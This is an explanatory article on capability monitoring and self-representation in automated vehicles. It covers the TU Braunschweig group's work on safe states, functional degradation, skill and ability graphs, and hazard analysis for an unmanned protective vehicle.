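# Self-awareness and capability monitoring in automated vehicles: the work of Markus Maurer's group at TU Braunschweig

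## Why should an automated vehicle monitor its own capabilities?

Capability monitoring means that an automated vehicle's driving system tracks what it can currently do, and how well, during the drive. A capability is something the vehicle must be able to do in order to drive, such as tracking other vehicles or braking. Engineers sometimes call a vehicle with such monitoring "self-aware". The word refers to a technical model of the vehicle's own state and limits and does not imply consciousness.

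Much of the work on this subject comes from the Institute of Control Engineering at TU Braunschweig, headed by Markus Maurer, who has held the chair for vehicle electronics since 2008. The institute also builds and drives automated vehicles. *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (Ulbrich, Reschka and colleagues, 2017) mentions the Stadtpilot project for automated driving in cities and aFAS, an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the motorway hard shoulder. Maurer's group holds that a vehicle driving without human supervision must track its current capabilities and drive differently when they are reduced.

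Without a human driver, an automated vehicle has to do all of the driver's tasks, including monitoring the vehicle itself. In *Ability and skill graphs for system modeling, online monitoring, and decision support* (2015), Reschka, Bagschik and colleagues set out these tasks for public traffic. Drivers watch the traffic and surroundings, operate the controls, and monitor the passengers, the load and the condition of the vehicle. German traffic regulations require them to check the passengers, load and vehicle before setting off. Cars have long measured some of their own condition, such as tyre pressure and battery charge, but in 2015 no technical system detected suspicious noises or vibrations from mechanical parts. Human drivers notice these, and most can then stop the car somewhere safe.

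How much of the monitoring the system must do itself depends on the level of automation, usually given on a scale from SAE International, an engineering association. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while a human supervises it constantly. A research prototype with a safety driver on watch therefore counts as Level 2, however advanced its software. At Level 3, the human may stop supervising but must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human fallback but works only under limited conditions, and a Level 5 system works without those limits. From Level 3 up, the system must therefore do the monitoring whenever it is active. Keeping a person on watch instead is a poor alternative. Reschka and colleagues cite older research on automation according to which people supervise machines badly, because too little mental work lets their attention wander.

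Developers design the system for limited conditions, such as particular road types, weather, times of day and traffic. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD).

Safety engineering gives a second reason for monitoring. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, developers first describe the system's intended behaviour as seen from outside (the "item definition"). They then assess the hazards and assign each an automotive safety integrity level, which sets how strict the development has to be. This level depends partly on controllability, which is whether the driver or other road users could still avert the harm. When nobody is supervising the vehicle, no driver can avert it, and what other road users can do depends heavily on how the vehicle behaves. Reschka and colleagues conclude that the vehicle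 must do more than stop after a failure and must also avoid endangering others, for example by choosing a safe place to stop. Koelln (2023), in a dissertation on hazard analysis, judges that the standard's methods are no longer enough on their own for autonomous vehicles.

### From Munich to Braunschweig

The idea that an automated vehicle should monitor itself is older than the Braunschweig work. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) traces the demand for monitoring to a 1987 text by Ernst Dickmanns, whose group at the Bundeswehr University Munich developed road vehicles that drove by computer vision. Maurer completed his doctorate in that group in 2000.

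In his thesis, *Flexible Automatisierung von Straßenfahrzeugen mit Rechnersehen* (roughly, "Flexible automation of road vehicles with computer vision"), Maurer proposed "flexible automation", in which the system sets the degree of automation during the drive according to the user's wishes, the kind of road and the system's current performance. The system may take over only the driving functions it can handle safely at that moment, with an attentive human driver as the standard for safety. The software stored the degree of automation it could currently offer and the degree the user had chosen, and applied the overlap of the two.

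A rule like this is useless unless the vehicle has some representation of itself. Maurer argued that it is unpleasant when people misjudge their own abilities, and that it can be highly dangerous when an agent, human or machine, ignores its limits. In a conference paper from the same year, which Nolte and colleagues quote, he wrote that the vehicle needs "a model of itself in order to react responsibly".

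The thesis illustrates the purpose of such a model with the decision whether to change lanes automatically. The decision-making software needs information about whether the vehicle can recognise lanes, recognise other vehicles and assign each vehicle to its lane, all with sufficient quality, rather than a list of the perception programs now running. Maurer also observed that people plan around their own limits all the time. For example, a driver who does not know a city goes around it, although the way through would be shorter. A colleague, Hock, had already made such limits a criterion in route planning, and Maurer extended this to the choice and execution of manoeuvres.

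Maurer tested the architecture in VaMP, a large saloon car, and demonstrated several degrees of automation, from cruise control with distance keeping to automatic emergency braking and combined steering and speed control. The monitoring was narrower than the idea behind it and, according to Nolte and colleagues, consisted mainly of metrics for control quality, which show whether the control algorithms are working properly.

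Two colleagues in Munich then gave capabilities a structure. In *Komponenten zur automatischen Fahrzeugführung in sehenden (semi-)autonomen Fahrzeugen* ("Components for automatic guidance of seeing (semi-)autonomous vehicles"), Siedersberger (2003) considers a vehicle to have a capability when all the conditions necessary for performing the activity hold. One such condition may be that a simpler capability is available, so capabilities form a network in which complex ones depend on simpler ones. Each capability ran as a small state machine with three parallel parts. One started and stopped the activity, another carried it out, and a supervising part kept checking the necessary conditions. If a condition failed, the supervising part reported it and the activity ended. Siedersberger implemented this in VaMP and in VaMoRs, a light truck, and tested it on driving missions that included evasive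 manoeuvres and stop-and-go traffic.

The other colleague, Martin Pellkofer, worked on decision-making. In *Behavior decision in autonomous vehicles*, Pellkofer and Dickmanns (2002) describe software "experts" for locomotion, perception and gaze control, and a decision module that uses their capabilities to carry out a mission plan. *Structure of behavior decision using skills*, a page on Dickmanns's website Dyna-Vision, adds that the system checks the links in the capability network before it activates a behaviour.

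Reschka and colleagues found a weakness in one form of monitoring that Siedersberger used. The system compares a planned manoeuvre, such as a lane change, with the position the vehicle reached, and uses the difference to assess its own performance. But it detects a problem only after the manoeuvre, so it may plan and execute at least one unsafe manoeuvre first. For safe driving, the planner needs this information beforehand.

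Maurer's chair brought the idea to Braunschweig, where Peter Bergmiller applied it to a different kind of vehicle. In a drive-by-wire car, electronic signals replace the mechanical connection between the driver's controls and the steering or brakes, so an electronic fault can reach the wheels directly. *Towards Functional Safety in Drive-by-Wire Vehicles* (Bergmiller, 2015) approaches such systems at the level of the whole vehicle. It centers on a "self-concept", which joins a model of the vehicle to a model of its performance. Bergmiller separated the capabilities from their technical implementation and gave each a performance value. He calculated these values by fuzzy inference, which uses graded categories instead of sharp thresholds.

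Reschka and colleagues thought the self-concept might carry over to automated driving, but Bergmiller's work did not explicitly consider perception of the surroundings or decision making, where good metrics are hardest to find. Braking performance is comparatively easy to specify, but nobody can write a complete specification for perceiving public traffic because too many of its conditions are unknown in advance. Without a specification, it is unclear what a performance value should measure. The group's skill and ability graphs started from this problem.

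Researchers outside the group give much the same history. In *How to Drive*, Pfab, Gehrke and Diermeyer (2024) of the Technical University of Munich credit Maurer with the first proposal to model automated vehicles by their capabilities and trace the idea through Siedersberger and Pellkofer to Reschka.

### What the vehicle represents about itself

For twenty years the group and its predecessors used terms like "self-representation" without defining them properly. In a 2017 dissertation, Reschka defined self-representation as an image of the system's performance in the current situation. Nolte and colleagues, Maurer among them, rejected this definition because it covers only performance, leaving out such things as the vehicle's shape, and because it clashes with the group's distinction between a scene and a situation. A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and the vehicle itself, and a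 situation adds the vehicle's goals. The vehicle's capabilities belong to the scene. The system determines later, when it makes a driving decision, whether they are enough for a given manoeuvre, because that depends on the vehicle's goals.

Their own definitions separate a process from a store:

- **Self-perception** is the process by which the system generates knowledge about its internal state. The raw data can come from internal sensors or from those that observe the surroundings.
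- **Self-representation** is the set of explicit internal models of the system's properties. From these models the system infers its own state and assesses which actions are open to it.

Nolte and colleagues borrow their description of self-awareness from one that NASA researchers wrote for aircraft and spacecraft in 2016. A self-aware vehicle is aware of its internal state and its surroundings, and it can assess its current capabilities and project them into the future. Self-perception and self-representation distinguish such a vehicle from one that is not self-aware, since a system can hardly predict its future capabilities without gathering knowledge about its present state or having models to store it in. Self-awareness also requires awareness of the surroundings, so these two abilities are not sufficient.

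The 2020 taxonomy puts five kinds of model into the self-representation:

| Model | Example |
|---|---|
| Shape | Wheelbase and track width |
| Dynamics | The greatest steering angle still possible, including any limit that a fault imposes |
| Capabilities | A performance metric for each capability, with the requirement behind it |
| Architecture | The links between the vehicle's functions and its software and hardware |
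| Non-functional requirements | The time within which a controller must respond |

Maurer's list of 2000 also included the vehicle's mission, the criteria by which it optimises its driving, and its "domain", which corresponds roughly to today's ODD. Nolte and colleagues assign the optimisation criteria to the vehicle's goals, which belong to the situation. They take the ODD out because listing it as one more model of the vehicle would understate its role. Most development assumptions start from the ODD, and it governs how the vehicle represents its surroundings as much as how it represents itself. They therefore treat it as a separate concept, closely related to the self-representation. The separation is partly a matter of classification, but it is useful for a system that has to compare its present capabilities with the demands of its ODD.

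A conventional diagnostic system monitors individual points in the vehicle and reports whether each component works. System-level monitoring may use the same reports, but it also infers what they mean for the driving function as a whole. If a rear sensor fails, for example, a diagnostic system reports the failure. A vehicle with a self-representation can determine that its remaining sensors don't cover enough of the area behind it to change lanes, while other manoeuvres may remain possible. Ulbrich and colleagues make a similar distinction within the vehicle's software, where self-monitoring supplies health states and errors, and the self-representation supplies the links between them.

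Diagnosis is still needed. Driving decisions can take seconds, which is too slow for some critical faults, and Nolte and colleagues accept that a vehicle may also need a redundant fallback layer that reacts much faster.

### Would redundancy make the self-model unnecessary?

Nolte and colleagues consider the objection that a vehicle could go beyond a fallback layer and duplicate everything. In a vehicle with fully diverse redundancy, every sensor, actuator, computer and algorithm has a counterpart of a different design, so one flaw is unlikely to disable both. When a part fails, its counterpart takes over at full performance, so the vehicle has little or no reason to change its driving. Monitoring can then be limited to classic techniques such as majority voting, in which the system compares the outputs of redundant components to detect when it should switch. On this view, an elaborate model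 of the vehicle's own capabilities is unnecessary.

The objection is serious because redundancy is ordinary practice. A doctoral project at the University of Stuttgart, ILS Stuttgart's *Approach for a holistic and quantified Risk Assessment of Actuator Failures*, notes that brake-by-wire and steer-by-wire systems rely on redundant communication and power supply because the driver is no longer a fallback. But this redundancy covers only selected parts and falls far short of duplicating the whole vehicle.

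Even a vehicle whose parts never fail can leave its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which its developers designed it. Public traffic is an open world in which almost anything can happen, while an ODD describes a closed world based on stated assumptions. Some of those assumptions may be false, so the boundaries of the ODD are uncertain. The vehicle therefore has to judge how close it is to the boundary and how likely it is to cross it. To do that, it must predict its own motion, which takes a model of its dynamics and some idea of its shape. It must also represent its capabilities, including whether it can still respond properly to the objects and events around it. By this reasoning, full redundancy removes the need for only two of the five models, those of the architecture and of the non-functional requirements.

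Nolte and colleagues also consider a fully redundant vehicle an unlikely design choice, mainly because of its cost and physical limits, for instance in sensor technology.

The part of the reply about the ODD is a logical argument. If a vehicle must stay inside a bounded ODD, and the boundary is uncertain, then it needs some model of itself, whatever redundancy costs. The argument fails only if a premise is false, as it is for a true Level 5 vehicle, which has no bounded ODD. The part about cost is a plausible judgement, but Nolte and colleagues give no figures for it, and cheaper hardware could weaken it. The point about physical limits is an empirical claim, and cheaper hardware would not help where every available kind of sensor performs badly in the same fog.

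The logical argument from the ODD also proves less than the group wants. Nolte and colleagues describe the capabilities this argument requires as "by-design" capabilities, the ones the vehicle needs to operate in its ODD at all. A fixed description of these might be enough for a vehicle that never lost any of them. The case for measuring, minute by minute, how far each capability has declined depends on expecting real vehicles to lose some performance and have to keep operating with what is left. That expectation rests on the judgement about cost and on the physical limits, not on the ODD argument.

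## What is a safe state, and how should a vehicle degrade to keep or reach one?

Safety engineers usually say that a vehicle that has lost some of its performance must keep or reach a "safe state". Reschka (2015) argues in *Sicherheitskonzept für autonome Fahrzeuge* ("Safety concept for autonomous vehicles") that standing still, which many people picture as the safe state, is often not good enough in public traffic. The chapter also appeared in English in *Autonomous Driving* (2016), which Maurer edited with three other researchers.

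### Acceptable risk, not least risk

ISO 26262 calls an operating mode safe if it carries no unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of an injury with its severity. Reschka concludes that a vehicle is in a safe state when its present and future risk stay below the threshold society accepts. Being stationary is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe state.

He considers the common term "risk-minimal state" misleading because it leaves out the threshold. The least risky option available may still be too risky. Emergency-stop assistants, which he discusses elsewhere in the chapter, illustrate the difference. When a driver loses consciousness on the motorway, these systems take over and try to bring the car to the hard shoulder. If the car can't get there, slowing down or stopping in its lane, with a signal to other drivers, is still less dangerous than driving on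 with nobody in control, but it may be far from safe.

To apply the definition directly, a vehicle would have to assess its own risk continuously. How much risk is tolerable depends on the situation, which for Reschka includes the relevant objects nearby, the intentions of everything that moves, the law, and the vehicle's mission and current performance. The vehicle would have to estimate the probability and severity of injury to each road user involved, for every way the situation could develop, and then identify the actions that keep the risk acceptable. Reschka admits that he knew of no technical solution. His definition therefore gives developers a goal but no way to calculate whether they have reached it, and the practical parts of his concept rely on conditions that they can check without quantifying risk.

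Ten years later, Maurer and others in the group returned to the definition in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025). They distinguish an absolute notion of safety, under which no risk is tolerable, from a relative one, under which a sufficiently low risk is. Engineers generally hold the relative notion, while the public and some lawyers lean towards the absolute one. The difference matters because developers can reduce the risk of driving in an open world but never remove it. Nolte and colleagues find that the German regulation on approving autonomous vehicles uses both notions, which leaves manufacturers unsure what they have to prove.

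Nolte and colleagues also widen the definition of harm. Reschka counted only injuries to people, but in the 2025 version harm can include violations of other things that people value, such as mobility or respect for the law. A car that stops at every doubt may injure nobody, but it strands its passengers and may block the traffic behind it, and the risk assessment can now include those harms. This change is sensible, but it makes Reschka's unsolved calculation harder, because somebody now has to weigh a small chance of injury against a blocked road. Nolte and colleagues leave the tolerable amount of risk to separately defined acceptance criteria.

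### When is a stationary vehicle safe?

For some machines, stopping is the safe response. A mobile robot usually becomes less dangerous the faster it stops, although Reschka mentions exceptions, such as an ironing robot that halts abruptly and starts a fire. The group's unmanned protective vehicle can also stop safely wherever it is, because it drives without supervision only on the motorway hard shoulder, at up to 12 km/h (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017). By contrast, operators can't simply switch off a nuclear power station, and its fuel still needs cooling after shutdown.

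What counts as a safe state for an ordinary car depends on where it stands and who can help. One of the four uses of automated driving that Reschka compares is a motorway pilot with a driver on board who need not watch the road but can take over. If the car stops in a motorway lane, the driver can probably drive it on by hand. If that is impossible, other drivers may see the car too late, and the passengers may have to get out in the middle of traffic. In a jam, the car may also block the corridor that drivers leave open for emergency vehicles. The driver then has to secure the car as the law requires. Breaking down on a hard shoulder or in an emergency bay is much less dangerous.

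In this case, the car is in a safe state when it is standing still, and also while it drives along its lane, if its speed and distance to other vehicles suit its current performance. The same conditions apply to full automation with a driver available, which extends to cities and country roads and to speeds of up to 240 km/h. The system must still choose a top speed it can handle.

In driverless valet parking, an empty car drives to a parking space at up to about 30 km/h. At that speed it has little more than a third of its kinetic energy at 50 km/h. There are no passengers to protect, and the planned route can avoid roads that the car can't handle, such as those with level crossings. But if the car breaks down, nobody on board can move it or put out the warning triangle that many countries require. Reschka finds it hard to imagine a car doing that by itself. Somebody therefore has to watch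 the car constantly, or the car has to call for help. A remote operator might then drive it to a safer place.

He considers the vehicle on demand, in effect a driverless taxi, the most difficult of the four. It has to handle every situation a human driver does, and it may carry passengers who cannot take over. Whenever it breaks down, it depends on outside help.

From these cases Reschka derives a set of requirements. An autonomous vehicle must know its current performance and its functional limits in the present situation, and it must always operate at an acceptable risk. It must be able to make an emergency call if it is moving at high risk or has stopped somewhere dangerous. A vehicle on a hard shoulder or at the roadside is in a safe state if it doesn't block traffic. A vehicle standing in a traffic lane is in a safe state only if all of these conditions hold:

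- The difference in speed between it and other road users is below a maximum, which Reschka leaves for others to define.
- It does not block emergency vehicles or their access routes.
- A driver on hand or a remote operator can quickly move it away.
- A driver on hand can secure it.

Taken literally, the last condition means that a vehicle without a driver can never stand safely in a lane, however slow the traffic and however good the remote operator. Reschka may not have intended this, since he says elsewhere that a car on a valet-parking trip could reach a safe state by stopping. Amending the list to let a recovery crew secure the vehicle would solve this, but the crew would have to arrive quickly. The condition about emergency vehicles is also stricter than his evidence supports. He knew of no studies on how often stopped cars would get in their way, and he left open whether designers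 of valet parking need to consider the problem explicitly.

Suppose a driverless taxi stops in a city lane because it can't interpret a junction. If a remote operator drives it away within a minute, it meets the third condition but fails the fourth. If the radio link is down, it fails both. The conditions also apply to only one vehicle at a time. A remote operator who could move one taxi quickly may not be able to move fifty quickly if the same fault stops them all.

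Earlier driverless vehicles could simply stop because they drove in protected surroundings. In the 2007 Urban Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA on a closed military site, vehicles drove with nobody on board and the organisers could halt them by remote control. According to Reschka, this was possible only because supervising vehicles followed them and the other road users were professional drivers or autonomous vehicles. A 2012 Nevada regulation, which he takes as a possible standard for public roads, requires a vehicle to be able to leave moving traffic at any moment and stop at the roadside or on a hard shoulder. That can take several lane changes, which require reliable perception, decision-making and control that a faulty vehicle may no longer have.

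### Degrading in steps

Functional degradation, also called graceful degradation, means giving up some functions to preserve the essential ones. Reschka traces the principle to biology, where vital processes continue when resources run short and less important ones slow down or stop. In an automated vehicle, the aim is to keep the risk acceptable while retaining as many functions as possible.

A vehicle may need to degrade because defects or software errors reduce what it can do, or because bad weather, poor light, unfamiliar situations or dangerous behaviour by others increase what it has to do. Reschka also mentions people who might deliberately endanger a vehicle once they recognise it as automated, and solar storms that disturb satellite navigation. The risk is greatest when both kinds of problem occur together. For example, a vehicle with a weakened sensor may cope with a dry, empty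 road but not with the same road in heavy rain.

The mildest responses are to drive more slowly and keep larger gaps. When the field of view is restricted, for example, a lower speed gives the vehicle more time to react to what comes into sight. The vehicle can also plan its manoeuvres more cautiously or rule some out. If these measures don't reduce the risk enough, it has to stop, and if stopping is also too risky, it has to leave traffic.

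Reschka also wants the vehicle to recover performance where possible. It can restart a failed software component, recalibrate a sensor or reconfigure the system to work around the fault. A restart takes time and may force other components to restart too, so developers often duplicate the critical ones. In the Urban Challenge, the Braunschweig team used the pause after an emergency stop to restart faulty components. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University kept spare software components on standby, which allowed a much faster switch, but their method did not monitor hardware, so it could only supplement redundant sensors and actuators.

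A 1998 project on autonomous driving in Lower Saxony had already arranged such responses in order of urgency. Reschka reproduces its seven fault codes and considers them usable for highly automated vehicles too:

| Code | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | OK | None |
| F1 | Maintenance needed | Take the necessary maintenance into account |
| F2 | Return home | Drive to the service station at reduced speed |
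| F3 | Park safely | Stop in the next available parking space |
| F4 | Stop immediately | Stop at the roadside at once without endangering others |
| F5 | Emergency stop | Brake to a standstill under control, with steering if possible |
| F6 | Emergency braking | Stop immediately by applying the brakes |

Suppose a car develops a fault in one of its rear sensors. If it can still drive safely at a lower speed, F2 might apply, and the car would go to the service station. If the fault spreads, the car might only get as far as the next parking space (F3) or the edge of the road (F4). If the steering fails too, the car may have only its brakes left (F6). The responses to more serious faults require less capability, but they are more likely to leave the car in a bad place. Reschka warns that F5 and F6 can leave a car standing dangerously in a motorway lane, so by his own standard they stop the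 car without necessarily bringing it to a safe state.

A car therefore has to respond early, because once it can no longer change lanes, it can't reach the hard shoulder. Reschka wants vehicles to store their measurements and analyse them for signs of a developing fault, so that they can respond before it fully develops. Even a few tenths of a second help. At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres per second, so if it starts braking 0.3 seconds earlier, it stops about 4.2 metres sooner. The gain is the same for a car with weak brakes, because it comes from the distance the car would have travelled at 50 km/h before braking.

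All of this depends on the vehicle detecting its faults and determining how serious they are. Reschka wants the vehicle to collect its monitoring results in its self-representation and use that representation to assess the current risk.

### The Stadtpilot system of 2012

The group had already built part of such a system. *A Surveillance and Safety System based on Performance Criteria and Functional Degradation* (Reschka, Böhmer and colleagues, 2012) describes how it worked in Leonie, a Volkswagen Passat estate car that the Stadtpilot project developed for Braunschweig's inner ring road. The software combined measurements into five performance criteria and used these to choose a response.

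Position accuracy depended mainly on the satellite and inertial navigation unit and on laser scanners that detected lane markings. The grip value combined signs of a slippery road, such as wheel slip, interventions by the stability control, rain and low temperatures. For the viewing area, the software checked which sensors were sending regular "heartbeat" signals and estimated how much of the surroundings they covered. The system operation status was based on heartbeats from all the hardware and software modules involved. The system reaction time was the sum of the processing times between detecting an event and braking. It was supposed to stay below one second so that the car reacted at least as fast as a human driver.

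A heartbeat is a crude measure of performance because it detects a sensor that has gone silent but not one that keeps sending wrong data. In Leonie, the perception software was responsible for checking the data, rather than the monitoring software.

Simple rules of thumb connected the measurements to the responses. In one example, each degree below 4 °C takes one point off the grip value, and each lost point lowers the maximum speed by 0.1 metres per second. At −6 °C, the temperature alone would lower the grip value by ten points and the maximum speed by 3.6 km/h. The engineers based such rules on the measurements they had and on situations in which the automation had switched off. The rules are easy to understand, but they don't tie the numbers to a level of acceptable risk.

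The design allowed the system to change driving parameters such as speed and following distance, alter a manoeuvre (for example, by lengthening a lane change), prohibit a manoeuvre, or force a safety manoeuvre such as a stop at the roadside. The system was meant to act only if doing so made the situation safer. If satellite positioning failed, for instance, an emergency stop could be less safe than staying in the lane under control until the signal returned.

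Leonie could do much less than this in practice. Only the grip value changed how the car drove. The other four criteria could only switch the automation off, which left the driving to the safety driver. Reschka and colleagues had no results yet for roadside stops or other safety manoeuvres. They expected the system to reduce how often the safety driver had to take over, but gave no figures.

In the 2015 chapter, Reschka reports that on public roads the car still handed control to the safety driver whenever it reached its limits or developed a fault, so its safe state there depended on a person at the wheel. The group had tried some of the milder steps of degradation, in which the car continued at a lower speed and with larger gaps, but only on the test site.

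## How do skill and ability graphs work?

Skill and ability graphs break the driving task down into capabilities small enough to specify and measure, and show which depend on which. Developers draw the skill graph while they design the vehicle. The ability graph is its counterpart in the running vehicle and adds a current performance level to every node.

### Two terms that swapped meanings

Reschka and colleagues introduced the graphs in 2015, using an "ability graph" for design and a "skill graph" for monitoring. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) reversed the terms, calling the original usage a translation error that came from misreading a German psychology dictionary. In the corrected usage, a skill is an activity that the system must carry out to reach its goals, and an ability is how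 well it can carry out that activity, given its internal state and the current situation. Braking, for example, is a skill, and how hard the car can brake right now on a wet road is an ability.

Not everyone adopted the correction. Pfab and colleagues still followed the 2015 usage in 2024. Within the group, Nolte and colleagues grouped both terms under "capability" in 2020. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) renamed the skill graph a "capability graph". The 2017 terms are still used, for example in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, 2026).

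### Nodes, edges and what they mean

A skill graph has one main skill at the top. Arrows, or edges, lead from each skill to the skills it depends on. Reschka and colleagues split each skill into at least two others until only sensors and actuators remain at the bottom. No chain of arrows may lead back to where it started, so no skill depends on itself, and a calculation that starts at the bottom always reaches the top. Reschka and colleagues compare the structure to the talent trees in the computer game World of Warcraft, where higher talents build on lower ones.

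In the skill graph, which is used during design, each edge holds the quality requirements that the lower skill must meet for the upper one. In the ability graph, each edge holds weights for how strongly the lower node's performance affects the upper node.

The edges show dependencies, not how data move through the software. In *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles*, Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues use steering to explain the difference. Data flow from perception through planning to the controller, and then to the steering system. A diagram of this flow shows why poor perception leads to poor steering. A failing steering system also makes the control worse, but the diagram does not readily show this dependency because the steering system comes after the controller. A skill graph shows both dependencies.

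### The cruise control example

Reschka and colleagues use adaptive cruise control as an example. It holds a speed set by the driver but keeps its distance from a slower vehicle ahead. Their design-stage graph is a skill graph in the 2017 terminology. The main skill depends on controlling the distance, controlling the speed and keeping the car controllable for the driver. To control the distance, the system has to select the vehicle to follow. This requires detecting and tracking moving objects, and estimating what the driver intends so that the system looks in the correct lane. Controlling speed and distance both require accelerating and decelerating, which depend on the powertrain and the brakes.

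Pfab and colleagues would leave out this graph's edge from selecting a vehicle to detecting objects. They split reading a book into recognising words and making sentences of them, with no edge between the two, because a reader can make good sentences out of the wrong words. By the same logic, software can select correctly from a faulty list of objects. Without the edge, poor detection would still harm the main skill, but the selection node would keep its full performance level, so two teams using different graphs could get different performance levels for the same car.

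In the ability graph, accelerating has two metrics: the greatest acceleration still available, and the delay between the command and the engine's response. A car close to its top speed might have only 0.1 m/s² of acceleration left and a delay of 1 second. If the driver has set a higher speed, the car can't reach it within the intended limits. Gaining another 10 km/h would take about 28 seconds. The ability to control the distance to the vehicle ahead is affected much less, presumably because a car that gets too close has to slow down, and its brakes still work.

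How much the missing acceleration affects speed control depends on the speed the driver has set. It hardly matters if the car is already driving at that speed, but it matters more if the car has to speed up to reach it. The metrics are the same in both cases, so a fixed weight on the edge can't be right for both.

Losses pass upwards through the graph. Reschka and colleagues write that a loss at a lower node always lowers the nodes above it. They also mark places where the system has an alternative, and distinguish three kinds of redundancy:

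- **Hardware redundancy** means several identical devices. Their example car has two sensors for the yaw rate, the speed at which it turns about its vertical axis, and can switch from one to the other.
- **Software redundancy** means programs that do the same job in different ways, which allows a majority vote.
- **Functional redundancy** means a different way of achieving the same purpose. If the car can't measure its yaw rate, it can estimate it, with some loss of quality. Other alternatives involve no loss.

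The rule that losses always pass upwards works poorly for redundant components. When one of two identical yaw rate sensors fails, the car still measures its yaw rate as well as before, but it no longer has a spare. Reschka and colleagues suggest also passing other information up the graph, including the state of redundancy, the calculation time and the uncertainty of the metrics. The system could then report full performance and a missing spare separately, which is more useful than a single lower number.

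### From a hazard to a requirement

In 2017, Nolte and colleagues showed where the quality requirements come from, which is not clear from the cruise control example. They used aFAS, the group's unmanned protective vehicle, which drives behind a work vehicle on the hard shoulder. Trucks crashing into such protective vehicles are a major cause of death among German road workers.

In its main operating mode, Follow Mode, the vehicle stays 80 to 100 metres behind the work vehicle and steers by the lane marking on its left. To pass slip roads, it closes the gap to about 10 metres and follows the work vehicle's path by radio, without using the markings. A United Nations regulation limits it to 10 km/h, and the developers allowed a tolerance of 2 km/h above that. They had also wanted it to drive around obstacles in the right-hand traffic lane, but dropped this as too difficult for the project.

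*Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) contains a full hazard analysis, which manufacturers rarely publish. The analysis produced 59 hazardous scenarios and 17 safety goals. The researchers listed the vehicle's functions, worked out how each could malfunction, and combined the resulting hazards with the situations in which the vehicle operates. Experts then rated each scenario for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (how often the situation occurs, E0 to E4), and controllability by the people involved (C0 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control). These ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Below A is QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough.

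A selection of the scenarios shows how the ratings combine:

| Scenario | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle swerves into traffic with steering beyond the specified limit | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Vehicle drifts slowly into the lane and a car hits it | S3 | E4 | C1 | B |
| Vehicle drifts slowly into the lane and a truck, its view blocked by another truck, grazes it | S2 | E4 | C2 | B |
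| Display shows the wrong operating mode, the vehicle drifts into the lane and a car hits it | S2 | E4 | C1 | A |
| Vehicle fails to react to a stopped car with a person standing in front of it | S2 | E2 | C1 | QM |

At first the team had a single goal for steering, not to cross the hard shoulder marking. This gave a high ASIL to everything involved, including the perception software. The team then split the hazard in two. A vehicle that turns sharply left can cross the motorway too fast for other drivers to react, so this hazard is rated ASIL D. With the steering limited to 3 degrees, the vehicle drifts sideways at about 0.4 metres per second and takes about 2.5 seconds to move one metre into the lane. Other drivers have more time to brake or steer around it, so the remaining hazard drops to ASIL B. Motorway bends are gentle enough for the vehicle to follow them within the limit.

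Perception of lane markings now needs only ASIL B, but that rating assumes that the limit works, so the ASIL D requirement now applies to the limiter. Engineers can build the limiter to ASIL D with manageable effort, while lane-marking perception is much harder to build to that standard.

The severity and controllability ratings rest entirely on expert judgement. The experts rated a car's collision with the drifting vehicle S2 in the scenario with the wrong display, but S3 in the other scenarios where a car hits the drifting vehicle, although they gave the same reason, a high difference in speed. An S3 in the wrong-display scenario would have raised the ASIL from A to B. Stolte and colleagues warn that expert knowledge alone may miss scenarios, and they expect vehicles with more functions to need better methods. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*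 (2026) applies their procedure to automated vehicles in a depot.

### Following one requirement down the graph

Nolte and colleagues take the goal for the remaining hazard, "always maintain a safe distance to the left lane marking", and trace it down the skill graph. The goal concerns behaviour that other road users can see, so the researchers attach it to the skill "follow hard shoulder", directly below the main skill. There it becomes a requirement for the vehicle to stay at least 0.28 metres from the marking.

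The skill of controlling the vehicle's sideways motion is further down the graph. The controller must not overshoot, or go past its target before settling, by more than 0.28 metres. During the drive, the monitoring software checks the overshoot against this limit. It can also calculate a performance level by comparing the vehicle's lasting offset from its target with the 0.28 metres. An offset of 0.07 metres, for example, would be a quarter of the allowed distance.

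The controller needs the vehicle's angle and distance to the marking, so perception must report how uncertain its estimates of them are. The system should also determine whether these uncertainty estimates are optimistic or pessimistic. A plausibility check has to detect false markings and real ones that the software missed.

However, the reasoning from the required distance to the overshoot is incomplete. If the vehicle aims for a path 0.28 metres from the marking and overshoots by 0.28 metres, it reaches the marking. To keep the required distance, it would have to aim for a path at least 0.56 metres away, and further if perception misjudges the distance. Nolte and colleagues do not specify such a path, derive the 0.28-metre figure or report a test drive with the metric. The example shows how developers can trace a requirement from a hazard to a measurement, but the figure needs more justification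 before anyone relies on it.

A fixed number is possible only because the protective vehicle has a narrow task. Bagschik and colleagues consider a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph (40 km/h) while a parked van hides two pedestrians. Their safety goal is to approach at an "adequate" speed. That speed depends on how far the sensors can see, how quickly the car can stop on this road surface, and what might be hidden behind the van. Developers can't determine these in advance for every version of the scene, so the vehicle has to calculate the speed as it drives. Developers can still use the graph to identify which capabilities the calculation needs, but somebody has to decide how much risk of hitting a hidden pedestrian is acceptable.

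### Why combining metrics is hard

Even if the metrics at the bottom of an ability graph are good, the system has to combine them. Nolte and colleagues point out that passing them up the graph unchanged adds little, because deciding on a manoeuvre requires knowing how well the vehicle can perform the whole manoeuvre.

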